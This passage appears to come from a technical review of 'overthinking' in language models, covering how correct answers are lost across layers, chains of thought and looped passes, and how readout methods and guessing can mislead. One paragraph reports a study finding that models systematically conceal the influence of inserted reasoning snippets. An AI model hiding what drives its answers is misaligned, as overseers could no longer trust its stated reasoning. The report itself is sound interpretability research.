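The result is less informative than it looks because "logical error" covers everything that is neither visual nor numerical. The judge also had to pick the best available label even when the cause was unclear, so a chain in which the model changed its answer for no visible reason counts as a logical error. The low share of calculation errors is easier to interpret, and it suggests that checking a model's arithmetic would recover only a minority of the lost answers.

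### A two-state model of drift

A model can lose a right answer and later find it again, so the harmful rate depends on both kinds of change. The following model is an illustration with invented rates. Suppose that a chain's forced answer is either right or wrong after each line. A right answer has a 4% chance of turning wrong at the next line, and a wrong answer has a 1% chance of turning right. Let p(n) be the share of chains that are right n lines after their first right answer, so that p(0) = 1. Then

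p(n+1) = 0.96 · p(n) + 0.01 · (1 − p(n)) = 0.01 + 0.95 · p(n)

and therefore

p(n) = 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.95^n

| Lines after the first right answer | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains still or again right | 96% | 82% | 49% | 26% | 20% |

Each line does little harm, but half of the chains are wrong after 20 lines. The share of chains with the right answer stops falling at 20%, when as many chains recover the right answer as lose it. If no chain could recover, only 2% would be right after 100 lines.

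Caldarella and colleagues measured a curve with a similar shape. After the first correct answer, the probability of remaining correct fell quickly and levelled off near 0.2 after about 100 lines. This comparison follows the description in their text. The label on their graph instead describes the probability that an answer that is correct at one line is still correct at the next. On that reading, a value of 0.2 would mean that four out of five correct answers disappear within a single line.

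The match with the illustration doesn't confirm its rates, because any pair of rates in which losing the answer is four times as likely as recovering it gives the same plateau. With rates of 40% and 10%, the curve would be close to 0.2 after just five lines.

Even the full curve wouldn't show that chains go back and forth between right and wrong answers. Suppose a fifth of the chains never lose the right answer, while the rest each have a 5% chance of losing it at every line and never recover it. The share of right answers after n lines is still 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.95^n, the same as in the two-state model, where every chain is equally unstable. Researchers would have to follow individual chains to tell the two models apart.

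The right-hand end of the measured curve also comes from an unusual group of chains. On the image benchmarks, the average chain had between 4 and 46 lines, so only very long ones continued for 100 lines after a right answer. A model probably writes that much when the question is hard or when it can't settle on an answer. An easy question that the model got right at line 3 before stopping at line 10 doesn't contribute to that part of the curve.

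For this reason, we can infer little from the plateau about how a typical chain ends. On GPQA, Qwen3's chains ran on average for about 97 lines past the point where the oracle would have stopped. Under the two-state model, about 21% of those answers would still be right at the end of the chain, but Qwen3 ended on the right answer in 72% of the chains that had reached it. Part of the gap may arise because Qwen3 chooses when to stop, and is more likely to stop once it has settled on an answer than at a random moment.

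### The weight of the first step

Liao and colleagues found another result that doesn't fit constant drift when they studied how much the start of a chain determines its end. They took 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 and had two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, write 64 chains for each. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word these models often use to start a new approach. Then they ended the reasoning after that step and had the model write its conclusion.

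When the first step gave a wrong answer, accuracy at the end of the full chain was 40% lower on average than when it gave a right one. The researchers had already excluded problems that a model always or never solved. When they split the rest by difficulty, the drop was 43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest, so the pattern doesn't seem to come only from hard problems causing errors at both points.

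In the two-state model, a chain is right 20% of the time after 100 lines, whether it began with a right or a wrong answer. In real chains, the first step has a lasting influence, which suggests that chains differ in how stable they are, or that the first step gives later reasoning a direction that it tends to keep.

Liao and colleagues then changed the first step themselves, which gives more direct evidence of cause. They took the conclusion of a successful chain, which contained the complete working, and removed the sentences that announced the answer. They placed the rest at the start of a new chain, added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. In a second version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working and left everything else alone.

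| Accuracy of the final answer (%) | Correct first step | Same step with the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

The changed number lowered one model's score by 66 points and the other's by 34. The test reproduces the brick example under controlled conditions. The rest of the working still supported the right answer, and the models could have checked it, but they mostly carried the false number through to the end.

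The column for the correct first step is more direct evidence about harmful overthinking. These chains began with sound and complete working, and only the word "Alternatively" was added to push the model away from it. Qwen3-8B still ended on a wrong answer 29% of the time, after writing almost 8,000 more tokens on average. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote fewer than 1,000 and ended on a wrong answer only 5% of the time. Longer continuations may give a model more chances to abandon the correct answer, but this comparison can't establish that because the two models differ in other ways.

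The setup is somewhat artificial. A model doesn't normally open its reasoning with a polished conclusion, and it might have given that text more or less weight than its own rough work. The experiment also forces the model to look for an alternative, which it may or may not do on its own in an ordinary chain.

### Words that reopen a question

Reasoning models often signal a decision to reason further with words like "wait", "but" and "alternatively". *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined these words in 6,023 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The average response contained 106 of them, and wrong responses contained twice as many as correct ones.

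That comparison doesn't show that the words cause errors. Hard problems could make a model both hesitate and fail, and a longer response has room for more of every word. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the model's probability of writing "wait" rose about a hundredfold. Doubt can therefore build up in a chain much as a false premise does, because the model continues from text that includes its earlier hesitation.

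A hundredfold increase can still be small in absolute terms. The model hadn't hesitated at all in these responses, so the starting probability was probably tiny. If it was 1 in 100,000, the insertion raised it to 1 in 1,000.

Ding and colleagues also made it harder for the model to write such words by lowering the scores of eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but", each time it chose a token. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same at every difficulty level.

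This result is better evidence that overthinking is wasteful than that it is harmful. If "wait" mainly led the model away from right answers, accuracy should have risen without it. Accuracy may have stayed level because the word leads to about as many corrections as new errors. Ding and colleagues attributed 86% of failures before the change, and 37% after it, to excessive reflection or running out of tokens. Since accuracy barely changed, other kinds of failure must have become more common.

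### Quantized models that don't commit

Hesitation does more measurable harm in compressed models. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds every weight slightly. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model at its normal 16-bit precision with the same model compressed to 3 bits using a method called AWQ.

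On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and the average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The researchers adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time, then used it to sort the errors by cause.

| Errors on 500 problems | All errors | Correct answer reached but not given |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 72 | 19 |
| 3-bit model | 265 | 139 |
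| 3-bit model, hesitation words penalized | 194 | 58 |

In 120 of the 193 errors that compression added, the model had reached the correct answer. The compressed model therefore kept more of its ability to solve problems than its accuracy suggests.

To find out why it abandoned these answers, the researchers gave both versions of the model the same text and compared their predictions at each position. They measured the difference with

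D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the 16-bit and 3-bit models give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree completely. It was largest, on average, where the compressed model wrote words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and smallest where it wrote mathematical symbols and formatting.

The pattern follows from how certain the model is at each position. If the token "=" leads every other token by 5 logits, a rounding error of 0.3 hardly affects the choice. At the end of a calculation, "so" may lead "wait" by only 0.2, and the same error can put "wait" ahead. Across all positions, D was closely correlated with the 16-bit model's uncertainty (rank correlation 0.92). Hesitation words were also two to four times more common among the 20 most likely tokens at uncertain positions than at certain ones.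 Small random errors in the weights therefore add expressions of doubt instead of affecting the text evenly.

The last row of the table shows a test of this explanation. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of 50 hesitation words, much as Ding and colleagues did. The number of cases in which the model reached a correct answer but didn't give it fell from 139 to 58, and total errors fell by 71. Penalizing 50 random words didn't reduce such cases. When the researchers instead raised the logits of the hesitation words, across several compressed versions and benchmarks, chains became up to 445% longer and accuracy fell by up to 34%. Changes in both directions had the expected effect, so the words probably contribute to the errors and don't merely accompany them.

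The effect was much weaker without compression. For the 16-bit model, the penalty raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 85.8%, a difference of one problem, even at the best of several penalty strengths. Ding and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed flat in this model. Larger models lost less from compression. The 14-billion-parameter version still scored 93.0% on MATH-500 at 3 bits, compared with 94.6% at full precision.

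The last column of the table combines two kinds of failure. In one, the model replaces its correct answer with a wrong one, as in the change from 6 bricks to 5. In the other, it finds the correct answer but keeps opening new lines of thought and never gives a final answer. This second kind also counts as harmful overthinking when a missing answer is scored as wrong. It may account for many of the 139 cases, since the chains average 23,400 tokens.

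### Longer chains and lower scores

Each additional step is a chance to make a mistake, even when the model doesn't hesitate. If every step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never repairs, a chain of 50 steps has a 61% chance of containing no such errors, and a chain of 200 steps has a 13% chance. *When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found, in Caldarella and colleagues' summary, that longer chains don't consistently improve performance. Accumulated errors could help explain this result.

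Accumulated errors and harmful overthinking only partly overlap. A model solving a problem that needs 200 steps can make an error at any of them. If an error at step 90 leads to a wrong answer, the model has failed without overthinking, because it had not yet reached an answer.

A model that scores lower when given more time to reason may have replaced right answers with wrong ones, or may never have reached the right answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) lists several ways in which longer reasoning goes wrong. Some models start from a reasonable assumption and shift to a misleading correlation as they continue, which could easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. All the models tested have trouble staying focused on complex deductions, which could have the same effect or keep a model from ever reaching the right answer.

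A benchmark average doesn't show whether a model reached a correct answer and then lost it or never reached it. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at a low reasoning setting and 55 at a high one. Its longer chains may have reached the right answer on 65 questions and then lost it on 10 of them. Or they may have reached it on only 55 and kept it every time, in which case there was no harmful overthinking.

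The two scores come from separate runs, so they are based on the final answers of different chains and aren't enough evidence that further reasoning replaced a correct answer. A question that the model got right in the short run and wrong in the long one isn't enough evidence either, because the long chain may have differed from the short one from the first line. The score can also rise while some answers change from right to wrong, as can happen across layers.

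For questions with short, checkable answers, forcing the model to answer at points along the longer chains would show whether it reached a correct answer and then replaced it. Programming tasks are harder to test this way. Caldarella and colleagues point out that a program can be partly correct, fail hidden tests or improve through later debugging. If researchers interrupt a model while it is repairing a program, a failed test may mean only that the repair is unfinished. They could save the code after each change and run the tests on every version. If an earlier version passed and the final one failed, that would show that the model had a working solution and then broke it.

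## Whether the lost answer was more than a readout error or a guess

Each extra intermediate answer is another chance to be right by luck, so a model that is only guessing can still seem to lose many correct answers. Oracle stopping, which picks a correct intermediate answer whenever there is one, counts these lucky guesses as knowledge. The method used to read an intermediate answer may also produce one that the model didn't have. Both objections apply to layers and to chains of thought.

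### How often a guesser seems to overthink

Suppose a model picks at random among four options at each of ten points, and each pick is independent of the others. It misses at all ten points with probability 0.75^10, or 6%, so oracle stopping gives it an accuracy of 94%. Its last pick is wrong 75% of the time, and at least one of the nine earlier picks is right with probability 1 − 0.75^9. The share of questions with harmful overthinking is therefore

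0.75 × (1 − 0.75^9) = 69%

Real readings aren't independent. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and neighbouring lines of a chain share most of their text, so a wrong answer at one point makes a wrong answer at the next more likely. To allow for this, let the guesser keep its current answer from point to point and draw a fresh one only with probability r. With m options and N points,

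harmful share = (1 − 1/m) × (1 − (1 − r/m)^(N−1))

For ten points, this gives:

| Chance of a fresh guess at each point | 4 options | 10 options | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 55% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 52% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 15% | 8% | 0.1% |

Correlation lowers the harmful rate considerably, but long chains raise it again. Caldarella and colleagues read Qwen3's answer at about 126 points on each GPQA question and found a harmful rate of 22.1%. Suppose an invented model always answers 41% of the questions correctly and guesses among the four options on the other 59%, with a 2.2% chance of a fresh guess at each point. It would match both Qwen3's harmful rate and its final accuracy of 55.8%, while making fewer than three fresh guesses in an average chain.

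The invented model would also score 55.8% before any reasoning, but Qwen3 scored only 37.0% without a chain. Reasoning must therefore have helped Qwen3 on some questions. Still, we can't rule out guessing from the harmful rate alone.

### Reading every question at the same point

Halawi and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing average accuracy at one fixed layer with average accuracy at the last. Blind guesses are right equally often at every layer, so they can't give one layer a real advantage over another. Choosing the best of many layers could still favour a lucky one, but each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, far too small to explain the 10 points that GPT-J gained with false labels when it was cut after layer 16. Layer 16 also beat the full GPT-J on all but one dataset, and layer 19 of Llama-2-7B beat the full model on all 14.

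Their accuracy measure also corrects for a layer that favours one label whatever the input, such as "positive" for every review. On a task with two labels, they count a reading as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. Liu's test of Llama-3.2-1B did not include this correction, although every right answer was "dog".

With this correction, a reading can count as correct even when the layer ranks the wrong class first. This happens, for example, if "negative" typically gets a probability of 30% and gets 40% on a negative review, with "positive" still ranked first. The measure therefore shows that a layer can tell the classes apart, but not that the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped there.

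The fixed-point test gives the opposite result for chains of thought. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut chains at every tenth of their length and made the model answer with a single letter. They tested five models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Average accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full chain on GPQA Diamond, and from 40–50% to 61–79% on MMLU-Pro. Only Qwen3-8B showed a substantial late decline, which turned out to be a readout error.

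Ballon and colleagues also compared the first and last readings question by question. The answer went from right to wrong on between 7% and 11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions. Comparing only two readings removes the extra chances to be right by luck that come with many cuts, but the first answer can still be a lucky guess.

The published accuracies allow a rough check. If a model's starting answers were random on the questions it ended up getting wrong, a quarter of them would be right on GPQA Diamond and a tenth on MMLU-Pro. The models got 27–51% of the GPQA Diamond questions and 21–39% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong in the end, so guessing alone would produce losses of 7–13% and 2–4%. The actual GPQA losses are about that size.

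On MMLU-Pro, the most accurate model missed 21% of the questions, so lucky guesses would explain a loss of about 2%, but the model lost about twice that or more. Educated guesses could explain some of the excess, because a model that can rule out five of ten options will guess correctly a fifth of the time. Ballon and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning leads models to wrong answers more often on harder questions, but GPQA also has fewer options per question, which could explain much of the difference between the benchmarks.

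### Open-ended questions as a test of luck

Caldarella and colleagues answer the objection by comparing question formats. They argue that if lost answers were mostly random fluctuations, multiple-choice questions should show at least as many as open-ended ones, but the harmful rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for open-ended ones.

These percentages leave out questions that the model never got right, which changes the rate expected from guessing. With four options and ten readings, the independent guesser is right at some point on 94% of questions and loses the answer on 69%, so 74% of the questions that it ever gets right end wrong. With 1,000 possible answers, it is rarely right, and when an earlier reading is right, the last one almost never is. Its harmful rate, calculated the same way, is 90%. Pure guessing would therefore produce a higher rate for open-ended questions,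 which is the pattern that Caldarella and colleagues observed.

Their argument is stronger for a model that knows some of the answers. If it knows half the answers and guesses the rest, the harmful rate among questions it ever gets right is 36% with four options but only 1% with 1,000 possible answers, because lucky guesses are rare with that many. Blind guessing among many possible answers can't plausibly explain a 24% rate.

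A model could still land on the right answer by guessing between a few plausible candidates. If it has narrowed a problem down to 12 and 18, one of which is correct, and can't decide between them, it has an even chance of being right at any given line, even though the problem isn't multiple choice.

In the text-only tests, the chains were also about three times as long on the open-ended AIME problems as on the multiple-choice GPQA questions. The AIME chains averaged 373 lines for Qwen3 and 514 for InternS1. Longer chains give a model many more chances to find an answer and then abandon it. A cleaner experiment would ask the same questions with and without their options and read both sets of chains at the same number of points.

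### Losing the same answer twice

If a model loses the right answer by chance, it might not lose it again on a second attempt. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, reports a test of whether the loss recurs. Its author uses "fragile correctness" for the suspected state in which the model currently favours the right answer but further reasoning can move it away.

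The author used Ballon and colleagues' method to test Gemma 4 12B on 1,198 questions. The model lost a right answer on 57 of 198 GPQA Diamond questions (28.8%) and 122 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions (12.2%), or 14.9% overall. A stricter count, which the post calls normalised loss, includes only 52 of these 179 cases, or 4.3% of all questions. The 14.9% rate is higher than the rates Ballon and colleagues found, probably in part because checking the whole chain for a right answer gives more chances to find one than checking only its start.

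The author then reran the lost questions from the beginning, and the model lost the right answer again on 46.8% of them. The rate was much lower for comparison questions that the model had ended up answering correctly or had got wrong throughout.

The post acknowledges that hard questions could produce the same pattern, and a simple calculation shows how. If the model guesses on 32% of the questions, and each of these has a 47% chance of showing a loss in any run, then the first run shows losses on 15% of all questions. Rerunning the questions that showed losses gives losses on 47% of them. Both figures match the experiment, even though the calculation assumes that the model never enters a fragile state.

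In about a quarter of the original loss cases, the model lost a right answer again in the rerun after giving it a probability above 0.9. The author considers these cases less likely to be guesses.

Ballon and colleagues found that models grew more confident in wrong answers at about the same rate as in right ones. On MMLU-Pro, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers even shrank for most models as the chain went on. If a chain contains the sentence "so it must be B", a model forced to answer will probably choose B with high confidence, whether it derived B or reached it by poor elimination. High confidence rules out a random draw at the moment of the readout, but the model may have guessed earlier and written the guess into its text.

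A commenter on the post pointed out that rerunning a whole question may reveal more about its difficulty than about the state of the chain at the checkpoint. They proposed keeping the text up to the checkpoint where the forced answer was right, removing the suffix that forces the answer, and sampling several continuations. If most of them reached a wrong answer, that would be evidence that the state was fragile.

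The author agreed that this would add some evidence but doubted it would add much. On a hard question, the model might guess correctly at the checkpoint, and most continuations would then end wrong because it can't solve the problem. The result would look the same as fragile correctness.

### Stopping compared with continuing

*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) prompts a model to complete its reasoning from intermediate points and analyses the distribution of the resulting answers. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) use sampled continuations of this kind to classify failures in 16 models on four benchmarks. They call an answer dominant at a given point if it is the most common answer among the continuations from that point.

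In their scheme, an "escape" is a failure in which the right answer dominates at the start but not at the end. In a "failed rescue", the right answer becomes dominant partway through and then stops being dominant. They separate these from a "stochastic miss", in which the right answer still dominates at the end but the model happens to sample a wrong one. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these failures.

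Requiring dominance makes it much harder for one lucky reading to count as a solution, and separating out stochastic misses keeps unlucky final draws from counting as lost answers. However, continuations alone can't show that further reasoning lowers a model's chances. Suppose that 70% of the continuations from line 20 end on krill. The average share after line 21, over all the ways the model might write that line, is also 70%, because every continuation from line 20 passes through line 21. The share can still fall along a single chain. A researcher who looked back at the 30% of chains that end on herring would find krill dominant at line 20 in all of them, so every one would look like a lost answer.

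Measuring the harm from further reasoning requires comparing stopping with continuing from the same point. If forced answers at line 20 are right 90% of the time and continuations from there are right 70% of the time, further reasoning lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. The LessWrong commenter in effect proposed this comparison.

Ballon and colleagues made this comparison only for partial chains on which a weaker model's forced answer was wrong, which they gave to stronger models. Given the first fifth of a chain from GPQA Diamond, the stronger models answered 21–34% of the questions correctly at once and 43–68% after reasoning further. Continuing clearly helped, but because the researchers had selected chains that were currently wrong, there were few correct answers to lose.

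Selecting checkpoints that are currently right creates the opposite bias, as the LessWrong author replied. Choosing the checkpoint before looking at the answers avoids this, as using a fixed layer does for layer-wise overthinking. A researcher could run the same question 100 times, force an answer 40% of the way through every chain, and compare accuracy there with accuracy at the end. Random guessing among four options would be right about 25 times at both points. A model that was right 60 times at the 40% mark and 35 times at the end would have lost more right answers than luck could explain.

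How much a partial chain is worth also depends on how well the model does without it. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured this with two small models on 89 problems from the MATH benchmark. He cut each model's chain at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut, with up to 1,024 further tokens of reasoning. He also ran the problems from scratch with various budgets, so that he could calculate

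advantage = success rate from the partial chain − success rate from scratch with the same total number of tokens

If continuations succeed 75% of the time and fresh runs 70%, the partial chain has contributed little, and the continuations succeed mostly because the problem is easy. Bulut classified only 1 of the 178 pairs of problem and model as depending on its partial chain. To qualify, a pair needed an advantage of at least 50 percentage points from continuing, on a problem that fresh runs of 4,096 tokens didn't reliably solve. Partial chains still saved computation. Continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where he could match the budgets exactly, with a median advantage of 31 points.

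A low success rate among continuations isn't enough to show fragile correctness. If fresh runs on the same question succeed just as rarely, the question is hard and the checkpoint has no special role.

Small samples create false reversals too. Bulut took 148 measurements with one to three successes in four attempts and extended each to eight attempts. Of these, 55 ended with three to five successes. Questions that a model solves about half the time therefore seem to be common among the borderline ones, and its answers to them can change between runs by chance.

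He also found that when Gemma-4 E4B worked from scratch, its success rate fell by at least 50 percentage points with a larger budget on 5 of 40 problems, which he interprets as overthinking. Each success rate is based on four attempts. If a problem's true success rate were 50% at every budget, its measured rate would still have a 14% chance of dropping that much between any two budgets, so chance could have produced several of the five drops.

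### What each readout can get wrong

The logit lens applies the output matrix to vectors that the model was not trained to produce for it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a teaching tool, gives an example in which the lens's top token differs from the answer the vector produces. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector at "Tower" in layer 20. Copying that vector into a prompt asking which city the Colosseum is in changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

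The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe it as learning per-layer transforms. In the notation used for the logit lens, it computes

scores(l) = W · LayerNorm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

where the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) translate layer l's representation into the one that the output matrix expects. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train A(l) and b(l) so that the resulting prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

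The correction helps when layers represent the same feature differently, but it can also hide overthinking, because the translators are trained to match the model's final output. Suppose the vector at layer 20 favours krill but also contains a cue that will later change the model's answer to herring. A translator that has learned what such cues lead to may already give herring at layer 20, so the readout won't show the reversal. A lost answer that appears even in the tuned lens is therefore fairly convincing, but its absence there doesn't prove that the model never favoured it.

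Forced answers avoid this decoding problem because they use complete forward passes and the model's normal output, but they change the text. Caldarella and colleagues insert a sentence. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) makes a smaller change, adding only the marker that ends the model's reasoning and a short prefix for the answer. Even this gives the model extra token positions at which to compute, and it may solve an easy question there instead of reporting an answer it had already worked out.

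Ballon and colleagues tested whether forced answers depend on the chain's content or only on its length and style. They replaced each chain with other text of the same length and measured how much accuracy differed from accuracy without reasoning.

| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's full chain | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
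| A chain about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Extra room for computation had almost no effect, so the gains came mainly from the content of the chain. The controls don't show that the model had settled on its answer before the researchers asked for it.

Forcing a model to answer can produce a drop in accuracy that looks like harmful overthinking. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell substantially between 90% and 100% of the chain. Ballon and colleagues traced the fall to a formatting command that puts the final answer in a box. The command appeared in 27% of the chains and biased the model towards answering "A" when they asked for a single letter. A researcher who compared only the accuracies at 90% and 100% would have concluded that the last tenth of the reasoning had turned correct answers into wrong ones.

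Another check is to have a different model answer from the same partial chain. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) repeats its forced answers this way, giving partial chains from four reasoning models to GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model. If GPT-4o mini also gives the right answer, the text probably contains enough to reach it, unless GPT-4o mini could have solved the question alone. The study measures redundancy only in chains that ended correctly, so it can't show whether a second model would also give the right answer in harmful cases, where the chain reached that answer and then lost it.

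Classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors can also mislead by detecting how hard the question is. Bulut trained one to predict, from the first four tokens of a chain by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whether the chain would end correctly. Given one successful and one failed chain drawn from a mixed set of problems, it scored the successful one higher 85% of the time. When both chains were for the same problem, it did so 50% of the time on average across 22 problems, which is chance. A classifier that seems to detect when an answer is about to go wrong needs the same test, comparing right and wrong answers to a single question.

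### Whether the model uses the answer

A researcher can sometimes decode an answer that has no influence on what the model does. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish methods that read a model's internal state from methods that change it to see how the output responds. Activation patching and removing components both change the internal state, so they can test whether a decoded answer affects the output.

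When Halawi and colleagues switch off everything after layer 16 of GPT-J, the residual stream reaches the top unchanged, so the result is identical to a logit-lens reading of layer 16 and can't independently confirm the lens. Switching off only the late attention heads helped GPT-J almost as much, and this result is more informative because the late MLPs still run and the answer has to pass through them. It is good evidence that the earlier layers held information that the model could turn into better answers.

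Patching could test a single lost answer more directly. A researcher could copy the vector from the layer where the lens output is krill into the same layer of a run on a neutral prompt. If the model then answered krill, the vector would have held the answer in a form that later layers can use. Liu's patches tested the influence of the labels instead.

The counterpart in a chain of thought is to edit the text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts invented snippets into a model's reasoning and finds that they change its outputs and that the model systematically conceals their influence. Liao and colleagues' altered numbers had a similar effect. Statements in a chain therefore affect the final answer.

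We can learn little from these experiments about answers that never appear in the text. If the model in the brick example never wrote down 6, it may have worked out that answer only in response to the added ending, in which case the later reasoning didn't revise it. Stopping at that line would still have produced the right answer, so the example is relevant to early exit even if it doesn't explain why the model later answered 5.

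## Looped transformers and answers lost over repeated passes

Decoding a middle state is easier in a looped transformer, a model that runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. It takes the vector that leaves the top of the block and feeds it back in at the bottom. If h(t) is the state after t passes and F is the whole block, then

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

After the last pass, the model applies its output matrix and picks a token as usual. Ouro-1.4B, an open looped language model, stores 24 layers, and its developers trained it to make four passes. Each token therefore goes through 96 layer computations, as many as in GPT-3, which stores four times as many layers.

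Overthinking in a looped transformer shares features with both other kinds. Every pass uses the same weights, as every token of a chain of thought does, so users can change the number of passes after training, and a reversal can't be traced to the weights of one late layer. But the next pass receives a continuous vector instead of a word. If krill is the top answer after the second pass and herring is after the fourth, the text contains no record of krill's lead, and later passes can erase it as later layers can.

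Loops also differ in how they receive the prompt. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes carry loops from re-read loops. A carry loop such as Ouro receives the prompt once, and after that the prompt exists only in the state that the loop keeps changing. A re-read loop such as Huginn starts from random noise and receives the prompt again at every pass. In this respect it is closer to a chain of thought, in which the model can attend to the question at every token.

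Each pass ends at the point where the model normally applies its output matrix, so researchers can apply that matrix after any pass without the logit lens's approximation. How a loop was trained still affects what an early prediction means. Ouro learns to predict the next token after every pass. Re-read models make a random number of passes during training, so almost any pass could have been the last. LoopUS, a carry loop converted from an ordinary model, predicts the next token of a prompt correctly 24% of the time after one pass and 42% after two. Its first pass seems to be preparation, so a wrong prediction at that point is little evidence of what the model can do.

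### What a second pass corrects and breaks

In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2026) call it latent overthinking when later passes turn right predictions into wrong ones, and they liken it to overthinking in chains of thought. To measure it, they fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a two-pass loop that follows Ouro's design. They had it predict every next token in worked solutions to mathematics, coding and other questions.

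| Share of tokens (%) | Right after pass 2 | Wrong after pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right after pass 1 | 71.0 | 2.1 |
| Wrong after pass 1 | 8.7 | 18.2 |

The first pass gets 73.1% of the tokens right. The second pass leaves 71.0% right, makes the other 2.1% wrong, and corrects 8.7% that the first pass got wrong, which brings the total to 79.7%. An oracle that runs the second pass only where the first was wrong reaches 73.1 + 8.7 = 81.8%. As with oracle stopping, the gain over the full computation equals the share of harmful cases, here the 2.1% of tokens that the second pass makes wrong.

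These harmful cases make up about 10% of the errors that remain after the second pass. The share was 39% for VGG-16 and about half for Qwen3's chains on GPQA, but those models had many more points at which they could reach a correct answer and then lose it.

A token counts as "right" here if it matches the recorded solution. If the solution continues with "So" and the second pass switches the model's top choice from "So" to "Thus", the token counts as broken although nothing has gone wrong. When two continuations are almost equally likely, small changes will also produce both corrections and losses by chance. The 2.1% therefore measures changed predictions, and it is unknown how many of them affect the answer to the problem.

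Fu and colleagues also tested the oracle on complete problems. When a model writes its own solution, there is no recorded solution to compare its tokens with, so they treated the top choices of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, as the correct tokens. Compared with two passes on every token, the oracle raised accuracy from 40.6% to 47.9% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and from 40.9% to 43.3% on a programming benchmark. On 100 questions from MMLU, it got two more right. The larger model contributes to these gains, because the oracle compares the small model's choice with the larger model's at every token.

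### Deciding which tokens get another pass

The looped model that Fu and colleagues built, called TaH, tries to approximate the oracle without knowing the right token:

1. The model makes a normal first pass.
2. A small network, the decider, reads the states from a shallow, a middle and the final layer, and estimates the probability that the token needs another pass.
3. If the estimate is below 0.9, the model outputs the token. About 93% of tokens stop here.
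4. Otherwise the model makes a second pass, with a small set of additional weights switched on. In this pass, it can attend to the states that earlier tokens had after either pass.

The researchers first trained the layers, running the second pass only on tokens that an ordinary fine-tuned model had mispredicted. They then froze the layers and trained the decider to recognise such tokens. The decider matched the oracle's choice about 83% of the time. By their count, the oracle stops after one pass on 81–88% of tokens, so a decider that always stopped there might do about as well by this measure.

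The benchmark results are better evidence that TaH works. All the models compared have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same data.

| Average accuracy on nine benchmarks (%) | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, ordinary Qwen3 | 29.9 | 47.5 |
| Two passes on every token, Ouro's design | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Two passes on every token, similar to TaH | 25.7 | 39.9 |
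| TaH | 32.9 | 51.3 |

Looping on every token didn't beat the ordinary model at either size, even though the second pass improved the Ouro-style model's next-token predictions. The Ouro-style model is a fine-tuned copy of Ouro's design, so the comparison doesn't cover the released Ouro, which its developers trained as a looped model.

The second pass accounts for less than half of TaH's gain. When Fu and colleagues forced the 1.7-billion-parameter TaH to stop after one pass on every token, it scored 49.6% and retained 2.1 points of its 3.8-point gain over the ordinary model. Training on this mixture of easy and hard tokens had improved the first pass.

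TaH's second pass would be very harmful if the model applied it to every token. About 37.0% of tokens are right after both passes, 10.6% become right in the second and 10.7% are wrong after both. The remaining 41.7% must be right after the first pass and wrong after the second. Training never applied this pass to easy tokens, and it makes more than half of the correct first-pass predictions wrong. With Ouro's design, which trains both passes on every token, the figure is about 3%.

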